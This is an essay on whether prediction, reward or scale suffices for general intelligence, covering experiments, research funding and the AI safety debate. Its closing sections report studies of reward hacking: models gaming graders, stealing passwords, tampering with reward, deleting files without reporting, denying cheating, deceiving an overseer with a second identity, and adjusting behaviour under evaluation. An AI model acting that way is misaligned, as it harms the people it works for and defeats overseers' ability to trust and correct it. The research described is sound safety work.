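Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task in which the hard token is easy to identify. Several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star, and every point has a number. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the number of the centre and the number at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from the centre to that end. The path is easy to find by starting at the end, because only one connection leads from each point back towards the centre. The model would then only have to reverse the list.

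Transformers failed at this, and so did Mamba, a different type of network. With five paths, they chose the right one about a fifth of the time, which is no better than guessing. They had fit up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, and the test examples had the same shape as the training examples.

The failure comes from the usual way of training models to predict the next token, which gives the model the correct answer up to each position. Once the model has the first step of the right path, it can find every later step by looking up the connection from the previous point. This shortcut requires no planning, and models learn it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements. When they gave a model the first step of a wrong path, it almost always followed that path to its end.

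Only the first step then still needs a plan, and the model's guess there doesn't improve at all until the model can trace the whole path backwards without a mistake. The shortcut removes most of the constant feedback that is supposed to be prediction's advantage, so the remaining problem resembles the safe whose 20-digit code gives no hint after a wrong guess.

Models solved the task when the researchers trained them to write the path in reverse. Some also solved the easier versions when they had to predict the whole path without seeing the earlier steps. The networks could therefore find the answer, and the data contained enough information. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to training on the next-token objective, since the failure persists even with plenty of data.

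*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how the task became a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn anything. It is a good counterexample to that idea, but not to Sutskever's argument, which is about models that predict well, because these models predicted the first step badly. As with reward, predicting well may require an ability that training to predict doesn't produce.

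Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish their result from a more common criticism, that small errors build up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Such a model might still have learned a good plan, and could recover it by checking its work and going back, but in the star task the model has no good plan to recover.

Researchers have since found other ways round the problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model also learned to predict the order of later tokens. It was the only one to get a perfect score on a star with five paths of length five, where models trained to predict several tokens at once failed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and Ahn train a model to predict its own next internal state as well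 as the next token, and report better planning. They say next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee a compact model of the world. A defender can fairly call all of these methods prediction, so "prediction is enough" is easier to defend than "next-token prediction is enough". But that is partly because the broader claim leaves engineers to discover which kinds of prediction are needed.

### A board that nobody described

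A model that predicts well may or may not have learned what produced its data. The classic experiment on this question used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The training data gave each game only as a list of squares, such as "C5, D6", without the rules or any mention of a board.

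Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have done this by memorising games. When the researchers trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that did, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the position of the discs from the activity inside the model. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the model was untrained. They also altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, which is good evidence that the model used this information to predict moves.

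A simpler probe, which could only add up the internal signals with different weights, did badly at first. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later researchers found that it was more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer on when it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared this result with the score a probe could get by assuming that no disc ever flips, which is correct for many squares. The simple probe closed 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. The finding survived this stricter test and supports the second step of Sutskever's argument for a game played on 64 squares.

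### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had been working out the orbits from the forces, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples, including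 one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search produced Newton's formula every time when applied to the predictions of a much simpler program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The strange formulas probably aren't laws the model had learned, since any formula fitted to bad predictions will look strange. But they do suggest that it had no single law to apply. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, and its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. To allow for this, the researchers gave the model two correct forces from each solar system in the test.

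Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello, and found that they often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When a model had to draw the whole board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, but its board still allowed the same moves as the real one. These results are compatible with the work with probes, because a probe shows whether the information is somewhere inside the model, while Vafa's tests show whether the model relies on it when learning something new.

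The models had still learned a lot from prediction. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy when trained to identify which colour had more discs, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

A smaller experiment gave three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the force at the other moments, and most of the results were poor. They had certainly read about Newton's law, but the researchers didn't tell them that the numbers were forces, so the difficulty was recognising that the law applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and models have improved greatly since.

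Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the most informative reply, in *From Kepler to Newton*. They noticed that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate word. The model had to learn from the data that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it learned this only roughly, so it could hardly calculate distances. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own errors.

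Their model then predicted well but still did not learn Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only the last two, which are enough to show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The number of past positions therefore determined whether the model came closer to Kepler's description of the orbit or to Newton's.

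The version that learned ellipses also predicted better, because it used many past positions, which helps to cancel out noise. In this experiment, selecting for better predictions would therefore have favoured ellipses over Newton's law. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Another reasonable conclusion is that the data were too narrow. For a single planet going round a fixed sun, an ellipse is a correct and very short description, and Newton's law offers no advantage. Newton's law would begin to have an advantage if the same model also had to predict tides, falling apples and comets that pass close to Jupiter.

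In the latest work, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added the physics more directly by training a model to predict each planet's angular momentum as well as the next token. Angular momentum measures the planet's rotation round the star and stays constant along the orbit. The average squared error of long forecasts was 1.08 without this extra training and 0.14 with it, in units based on the distance from the Earth to the Sun. When both models also received the planets' speeds and masses, the gap was much smaller, 0.23 against 0.14, and the model with the extra training did better in only three of five runs. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from information that is hard to extract from the positions alone.

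### Who chooses the actions?

Silver and colleagues reject prediction as a rival to reward because it gives an agent no principle for choosing what to do. The Othello model illustrates this. As *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out, the model, unlike AlphaZero, was trained to predict valid moves rather than to win. It keeps track of the board, but it would play very badly, because it learned from games in which nobody was trying to win and so assigns about the same probability to a brilliant move as to a terrible one.

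Sutskever's third step suggests a reply. Human text describes many people pursuing goals, so we can use a predictor to work out what someone with a particular goal would do next, and then do it. If the record of a game begins "The following game was won by the world champion", good predictions of the champion's moves are good moves. The predictor doesn't need a goal of its own, which some safety researchers consider an advantage.

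This reply works, but it requires several things besides prediction. Somebody has to describe the agent and its goal. A program has to pick one of the predicted actions, carry it out and feed the result back to the model. Even producing a paragraph of text takes such a loop. As Sutskever explained to Greenberg, the program feeds each of the model's predictions back in as input to get the next one. This set-up is therefore a background condition, like the squirrel's body.

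The program added to a predictor may contribute very little to the system's abilities, or it may contribute most of them. A simple loop that produces nonsense with a poor predictor produces a useful assistant with a good one, so in that case the predictor deserves most of the credit. But if we attached AlphaZero's search program to the Othello model's knowledge of the board, and gave it the rule for who wins, the result might play well. The search would then supply the goal of winning and much of the skill. Even the ideal predictor needs this kind of addition in theory. AIXI, one of the impossible algorithms that Gwern mentions, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule that chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

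A predictor can also go wrong when it treats its own choices as evidence. Suppose that in a set of medical records, doctors prescribe a certain antibiotic only after a test has found bacteria. A model continuing a new record writes the prescription itself, without any test. It may then predict that the patient has a bacterial infection and will recover, because the prescription was a reliable sign of infection in the earlier records. A system can correct such errors by acting and learning from the results, as in reinforcement learning.

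Leading laboratories now combine prediction with training on reward. In 2020, Gwern imagined a giant pretrained model serving as the core of an agent that plans and learns from reward on thousands of tasks, and in October 2025 he added a note that this was roughly what had happened. We therefore can't tell from the achievements of the leading systems in 2026 whether prediction alone is enough. The closest evidence comes from models that have had no training on reward. Yue's team found that such models could solve many hard problems if they had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that they had already learned much of what they needed from prediction, although something else had to identify the correct attempt.

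The line between training by reward and training by prediction is also blurry, because reward can be used to choose the answers a model learns to predict. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a model that multiplies a string of 1s and −1s. Some of its answers are long and show every step, while others are short and give only the result. In each round of training, the model writes answers and is then trained to predict the ones that earned a reward. The paper proves that the first round is equivalent to ordinary next-token prediction on a different mixture of long and short answers. For example, if 10% of the answers are long and always right, and the short ones are right half the time, long answers make up about 18% of those kept for training.

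### Swapping text for reward or video

Sutskever argues that predicting human text well requires understanding people and the world, so training a model to predict it should produce that understanding. The substitution test shows which parts of this argument matter.

| Replacement | Does the task still demand understanding? |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward in a rich world | Yes, according to the argument for reward |
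| Compress video of everyday life | Yes, at least of how objects, animals and people behave |
| Store all human text | No, because a hard disk can do it |
| Predict a long record of coin tosses | No, because there is nothing to learn except how often heads comes up |

The argument fails if "predict" is replaced with "store", or if the data are coin tosses. But it applies about as well to maximising reward and compressing video as to predicting text. Sutskever allowed for part of this when he told Greenberg that the same reasoning might apply to "some other modality" than text. The argument is therefore a reason to choose a demanding task with rich data, but not to choose text prediction over other such tasks.

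Learning to predict the next moment of a video doesn't guarantee accurate longer forecasts, even for a system as simple as a pendulum. Christou and colleagues trained a small model on images of a swinging pendulum to predict features of the next image. When it had to continue for 20 seconds on its own predictions, its typical error in the pendulum's angle was about 50 degrees. A version that made the forecast with learned equations of motion was wrong by about 13 degrees. The first model had seen only 200 short clips, so a larger one might do far better.

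The experiments with games and orbits fit an argument from demand better than they first appear to. Predicting legal Othello moves requires knowing only enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, and the models often recovered no more than that. Predicting single orbits requires modelling ellipses, which is what Liu's best predictor learned. AlphaZero learned only what board games demand, and bacteria have never needed to plan. In all these cases the learner acquired roughly what its task required and little more. Whether such a task leads to *general* intelligence then depends mainly on how much the world or the data demands, and on whether the learner can find an easier solution that works.

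Prediction is usually a much faster way to learn about the world than reward, because it provides feedback on every token. A reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit of information, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

The squirrel's wood is demanding because of weather, trees and other animals, whereas human text is demanding because intelligent people wrote it, having already sorted the world into objects, causes and reasons. Gwern compares people to the bacteria that filled the Earth's air with oxygen, because we constantly produce data in which logic and causality are implicit. A model trained on that data starts with the results of several thousand years of human thought, which makes predicting text more plausible as a way to build general intelligence. It also means that this method has only been tried in a world that already contained general intelligence.

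## How have these claims directed research and money?

The three claims are hard to state precisely, but they have still influenced what laboratories build and what investors pay for. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described how this happened with scale. He said that from 2012 to 2020 researchers tried various ideas to see what would work. After GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared, everyone took the word "scaling" as a guide to what to do. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that putting more data and computation into a larger network would produce a better model. Paying for research is riskier, because a company can only tell its researchers to come up with something.

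A vague slogan can still direct a field. "Scale is enough for general intelligence" doesn't specify how much scale or by when, but companies know how to scale up. They can count chips, get a price for them and use a scaling law to forecast the loss they will reach. "Find out what is missing" may be better advice, but it is harder to budget for.

The cautious choice for each company can be a poor choice for all of them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies can each spend a billion dollars on either scaling or a new idea. Scaling is certain to improve a company's model by 5%. A new idea has a 10% chance of improving it by 100% and otherwise achieves nothing. The new idea is worth twice as much on average, but a company that chooses it will probably fall behind its rivals. If all ten companies scale, everyone's models get 5% better. If they try ten unrelated ideas, there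 is about a 65% chance that at least one will work, and the other companies can then copy it. Sutskever told Patel that when one company makes an advance, its competitors normally scramble to produce something similar, and prices fall. This benefits customers but gives each company less reason to take the risk first.

By 2025, in his view, scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", with everyone doing the same thing and more companies than ideas. He also blamed the terms "AGI" and "pretraining". People coined "AGI" in reaction to "narrow AI", the name for programs that could play chess and do nothing else. Pretraining seemed to lead straight to AGI because it improved a model at nearly everything at once. He thinks both terms "overshot the target", because people learn on the job rather than starting out knowing how to do every job.

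OpenAI's departure from robotics shows how relying on scale can rule out research where data is scarce. When Patel asked in 2023 whether leaving had been the right decision, Sutskever said that even a hundred robots would have been a giant operation and produced little data, and that OpenAI would have had to become a robotics company. By then he thought a company willing to build many thousands of robots could make progress, and he believed some were trying. OpenAI's decision was reasonable, but decisions like it also affect the evidence about scaling. If laboratories work only where data is plentiful, scaling's successes will be concentrated there, and nobody will learn what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

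### Counting papers and computers

Conference papers give one measure of how far research has narrowed. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed the topics of 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The table compares the yearly totals with the number of papers with "language model" among their keywords.

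| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 4% | about 8,400 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

That is a big shift in three years, and the count misses papers that study these models under another name. But the number of other papers nearly doubled in that time, so language models did not crowd out everything else. Papers on diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, account for some of that increase, rising from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,100 in 2025.

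Arguments for scale were probably not the main cause of the surge in papers, which began only in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. GPT-3 and the scaling laws that Sutskever mentions date from 2020. Researchers seem to have responded more to a successful product than to a theory. "Reward is enough" had even less effect, since the number of papers on reinforcement learning grew steadily. Reinforcement learning was still the most common topic across the five conferences until large language models overtook it in 2024.

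Researchers can also measure narrowing by comparing the words in randomly chosen pairs of papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI, while the variety of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. Stock phrases can distort this measure. The health and life sciences also seemed to be narrowing, but much of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 phrases unrelated to a paper's topic.

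Companies dominate large-model development far more than any topic dominates the conferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them without academic partners, and universities built one. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for record-breaking results, so the list favours organisations with large budgets.

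The same report puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A university group with 64 H100s would have about 1/270,000 of that capacity. Sutskever thinks that is still plenty for some kinds of discovery. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper each used at most 64, which he thinks equal about two of today's chips.

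Patel objected that somebody also has to find out which ideas are good. Researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working as they gave it more computation, and Sutskever agreed. A university group can therefore often come up with an idea but lack the money to show that it matters. This is even harder for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage hardly shows in small models. Some of what companies spent on scale therefore also paid for tests of ideas that had begun as cheap experiments.

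### A billion dollars for learning without human data

The claim about reward attracted large sums too, though later. Silver and Sutton turned it into a research programme in a 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a talk Silver gave on the idea in Heidelberg that September. Silver said that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He wanted AI to move from the "era of human data" to an "era of experience", and he showed a video of a baby picking up toys, handling them and putting them down.

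Two months later, a friend of Silver's registered the company Ineffable Intelligence. Silver left DeepMind and became a director in January 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. This was the largest seed round (a start-up's first major fundraising) in Europe up to that time.

Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* why Sequoia Capital co-led the round. They describe a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. If the company keeps to that, it will come close to testing what reward can do alone, without human data. EQT Ventures, another venture firm, grants in *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that training on human data "has worked astonishingly well", but points out that evolution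 produced minds when there was no earlier intelligence to imitate. That is a good argument that reward could be enough in principle. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success doesn't show an investor what a learner can do with a billion dollars.

In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, including Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026), which reported the deal, calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer. In September the company added six "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. His work is relevant because "Reward is enough" left room for algorithms that nobody had found yet. Kahn mentions no technical results, which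 is not surprising five months after the company got its money.

At the same Heidelberg meeting, the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, as in a game of Go, but faces a serious obstacle with physical equipment, where experiments take time and money. Another physicist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example of the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. If a learning system got the settings wrong, the protons would hit a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes before it makes a big one.

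Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. He left Keen, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, in July 2026 to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). On the podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also argue that an agent must keep learning while it works because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, much of that learning will have to happen in the physical world, where Cranmer's objection is strongest. Two of the four people who wrote "Reward is enough" therefore run companies based on learning from experience, but they differ about scale. Silver's company is renting some of the newest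 AI chips, while Sutton's aims to use about as much power as a human brain.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is a bet that present methods generalise too poorly. It had raised $3 billion when he spoke to Patel in 2025. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies have to divide their computing between products and many lines of research, and that SSI had enough computing to test its ideas.

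These companies show that by 2026 investors would fund people who thought the main approach lacked something, at least if those people were already famous. The sums are small for the industry. Ineffable's $1.1 billion is about 0.4% of the $285.9 billion that Quartz reports for private investment in American AI in 2025. But that total covers AI companies of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much investors put into scale.

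### Did the field lose five to ten years?

François Chollet thinks the concentration on language models has done enormous harm. He created the ARC puzzles, which are easy for most people and test whether a system can handle problems unlike any it has seen. In June 2024, he said on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI, probably by five to ten years. He said it had caused other laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had started a wave of excitement that drew new resources into language models, which he considered an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the charge in TechRadar in October.

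Chollet is right that AI research has become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 the numbers were about equal. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about how to make machines learn as well as people do, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Mike Knoop, who appeared on the podcast with Chollet, argued that the field got transformers through open sharing. Belief in scale may not have caused the secrecy, because a company with a valuable idea about reward would also have reason to hide it.

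Chollet also said that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but that progress was faster because they explored more directions. That figure looks too high for researchers, since the number of papers at the five conferences rose only about sixfold between 2017 and 2024. Whether progress was faster depends on how we measure it. Even if it was, the reason may instead be that researchers found the easier ideas first.

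Defenders of concentration can point to the systems of 2026. Since Chollet said on the podcast that existing technology had reached a plateau, AI has solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems and proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. He could fairly answer that laboratories achieved this partly by adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning at run time, and that he had called for deeper search. But they added these methods to language models, so language models, the supposed off-ramp, have led much further than he expected.

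Investors came to AI because language models worked well enough to sell. Without those models, much of the money would probably have gone to other industries. This is another weakness in the charge, which assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to better ideas in AI. Chollet's case is stronger on talented researchers, because their number can't grow as fast as a budget and they might have spent these years on something else.

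The success of language models doesn't show that a wider search would have done worse. Nobody can rerun the 2020s without GPT-3, but later discoveries could make one side's account more believable. If Oak Lab or Ineffable builds a generally intelligent agent that could have run on the computers of 2019, using ideas already known then, Chollet would have a strong case that the field overlooked it. If the agent needed the chips of 2026, which demand for language models helped to pay for, the boom would look more like useful preparation. If such companies keep failing despite generous funding, Chollet's case gets weaker, though Lakatos's warning that a failing programme can recover applies to them too.

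Case and Danger have tested a neglected approach on a small scale. Their program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network and solves ARC puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of the test, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this matches the top three contest entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those entries were tested on a different, private set of puzzles.

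AlexNot's score is impressive for the price, but it still failed nearly seven puzzles in eight. It reached 31.53% when combined with the previous year's best neural network, and its makers do not want the field to return to purely symbolic methods. Their result suggests that the older symbolic approach deserved more attention, but because Anthropic's Claude models helped them with the code and the research, we can't tell how far that approach would have got without language models.

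Evidence of this kind could not confirm a figure such as five to ten years. To calculate it, we would need to know when AGI will arrive and when it would have arrived if history had gone differently.

The two sides also measure progress differently. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model that proves theorems after reading trillions of words may not impress him. Researchers could test his charge that language models were an off-ramp by comparing how many examples the best systems of 2019, 2023 and 2026 need to learn an unfamiliar skill. If the number has fallen steeply, the charge is wrong even by his own standard. If it has barely changed, the boom has produced very useful machines without much progress of the kind he wants.

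## How have these claims shaped the debate on AI safety?

Safety researchers have taken up the three claims because a view about what makes a machine intelligent usually suggests where the danger lies and what might reduce it. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. If reward is enough, the danger seems to lie in the choice of reward. If scale is enough, governments can monitor the largest training runs. If prediction is enough, perhaps nobody needs to build a machine with goals at all. None of these conclusions follows from the original claim alone.

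### If almost any reward will do

Silver and colleagues think that the choice of reward may hardly matter for intelligence. In their example, an agent that collects pebbles might found a company, even though nobody needs the pebbles. If so, a machine could become very capable without having a good or even sensible goal. People who worry about AI often start from this idea. In November 2026 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, according to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026).

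But if almost any reward can produce intelligence, a good one can too. Silver and colleagues count this as an advantage of reward over free energy, since it lets designers choose from a wide range of goals. The argument applies equally to good and bad goals, so it shows only that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goal. To conclude that such machines are dangerous, we also need a reason to think that good goals are hard to specify, or that a system will end up with a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

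### Does a system trained on reward want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training a system to maximise reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Many people have assumed that it does, and that the system will eventually seize control of whatever supplies the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, so the robot gets better at tidying. The robot can improve in this way without thinking about the button, let alone preferring a button press to a tidy room.

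Turner used a form of the substitution test, replacing "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater", which made it much less obvious why a robot would want one. He also noted that a robot trained in a blue room sees blue walls whenever it tidies successfully, but nobody expects it to seek out blue walls. Finally, he rejected the argument that training selects systems that get a lot of reward and must therefore produce systems that want it. He said this "would prove too much", because evolution selected people for spreading their genes and most people have other aims.

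Replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" shows that people were persuaded partly by the word "reward" itself. But "cognition-updater" is also biased, since it sounds like something nobody could want. Turner's argument establishes that a trained system *need not* seek reward, which is weaker than showing that it won't.

The comparison with blue walls also fits a robot in one room better than a language model. A model that trains on thousands of different tasks encounters any particular detail in only a few of them, but its work is graded in all of them. Turner accepted that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. He has since withdrawn another of his arguments, that a system would not know about reward early enough in training to make it a goal. He acknowledges in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that language models have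 read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives another reason for caution. A very simple training algorithm, with no model of the world and no idea of reward as a goal, can produce a network that has both. In the example, the network learns to estimate the probability that the environment has switched, and to change its behaviour after five failures because that is the best way to get more reward.

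Turner first read "Reward is enough" as making the mistake his essay attacks. One reader replied that the two positions are compatible if we distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained system tries to achieve, just as we distinguish what evolution selects for from what people want. Turner then accepted that he had misunderstood part of the paper, but he kept some of his objections.

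It seems that rewarding a machine for collecting pebbles could make it intelligent even if it ended up caring about something else, such as beaches or a company it had founded. This matters for safety because it means we can't infer a system's goal from its reward. The goal might be dangerous even though the reward was harmless, and a foolish reward might still produce a harmless goal.

### What models do when they know about the grader

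By 2026, researchers could test some of this on real models. They call it "reward hacking" when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Turner divides this into two kinds. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. He considers nearly all known cases to be specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually into altering its own reward, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser.

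Two studies in the summer of 2026 made that prediction look less certain. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of programming loop while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy read the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first style. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate minus the second's, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

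They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at ability, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the model's preference between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, the researchers measured an openly available model before and after another group trained it to cheat, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

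In one example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. It gave up the task to get the reward, which is the choice Turner used to define a reward optimiser. But one answer doesn't show that the model does this reliably, and the researchers can't tell from their measure whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

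In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) went further and deliberately produced such a model. At Anthropic, they trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to obtain an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model still behaved well when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

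Turner could answer that Anthropic chose the tasks because they invited cheating, so the result was hardly spontaneous. But the researchers consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for a normal training run without their usual precautions. Turner is still right that reward doesn't become a system's goal by definition, but the result casts doubt on his forecast.

A system may be dangerous even if it does not want reward. One reader of Turner's later essay suggested that models such as o3 want to "solve the task", where "solve" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and that this could be unsafe for similar reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the worry to a family of related motives, some of which may be safer than others. For example, a system that cares only about the reward for its next action has less reason to plan a takeover than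 one that cares about a whole task.

### Does 0.8% mean that the problem is nearly solved?

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

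All the leading laboratories use reinforcement learning, so such a wide range suggests that training on reward doesn't inevitably produce models that cheat. Other conditions evidently matter, such as how easily models can fool their graders during training and how hard a company works to prevent cheating. The results also support a hopeful argument, which a reader put to one of Turner's fellow researchers, that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway because an agent that fakes its work is not very useful. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models.

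Results from other tests were worse. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of programming tasks. How often a model cheats depends on the test as well as the model.

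A low cheating rate is also hard to interpret if models recognise tests. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto that systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that pursues a high score has good reason to behave well when a task looks like a test of its honesty. Researchers could check for this by measuring Astra's grader gap. A low cheating rate would be much more reassuring if the gap were also small.

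Christiano's main message was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. He described a test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public website, then created a second identity to persuade the person in charge that the code was acceptable. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as calling the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

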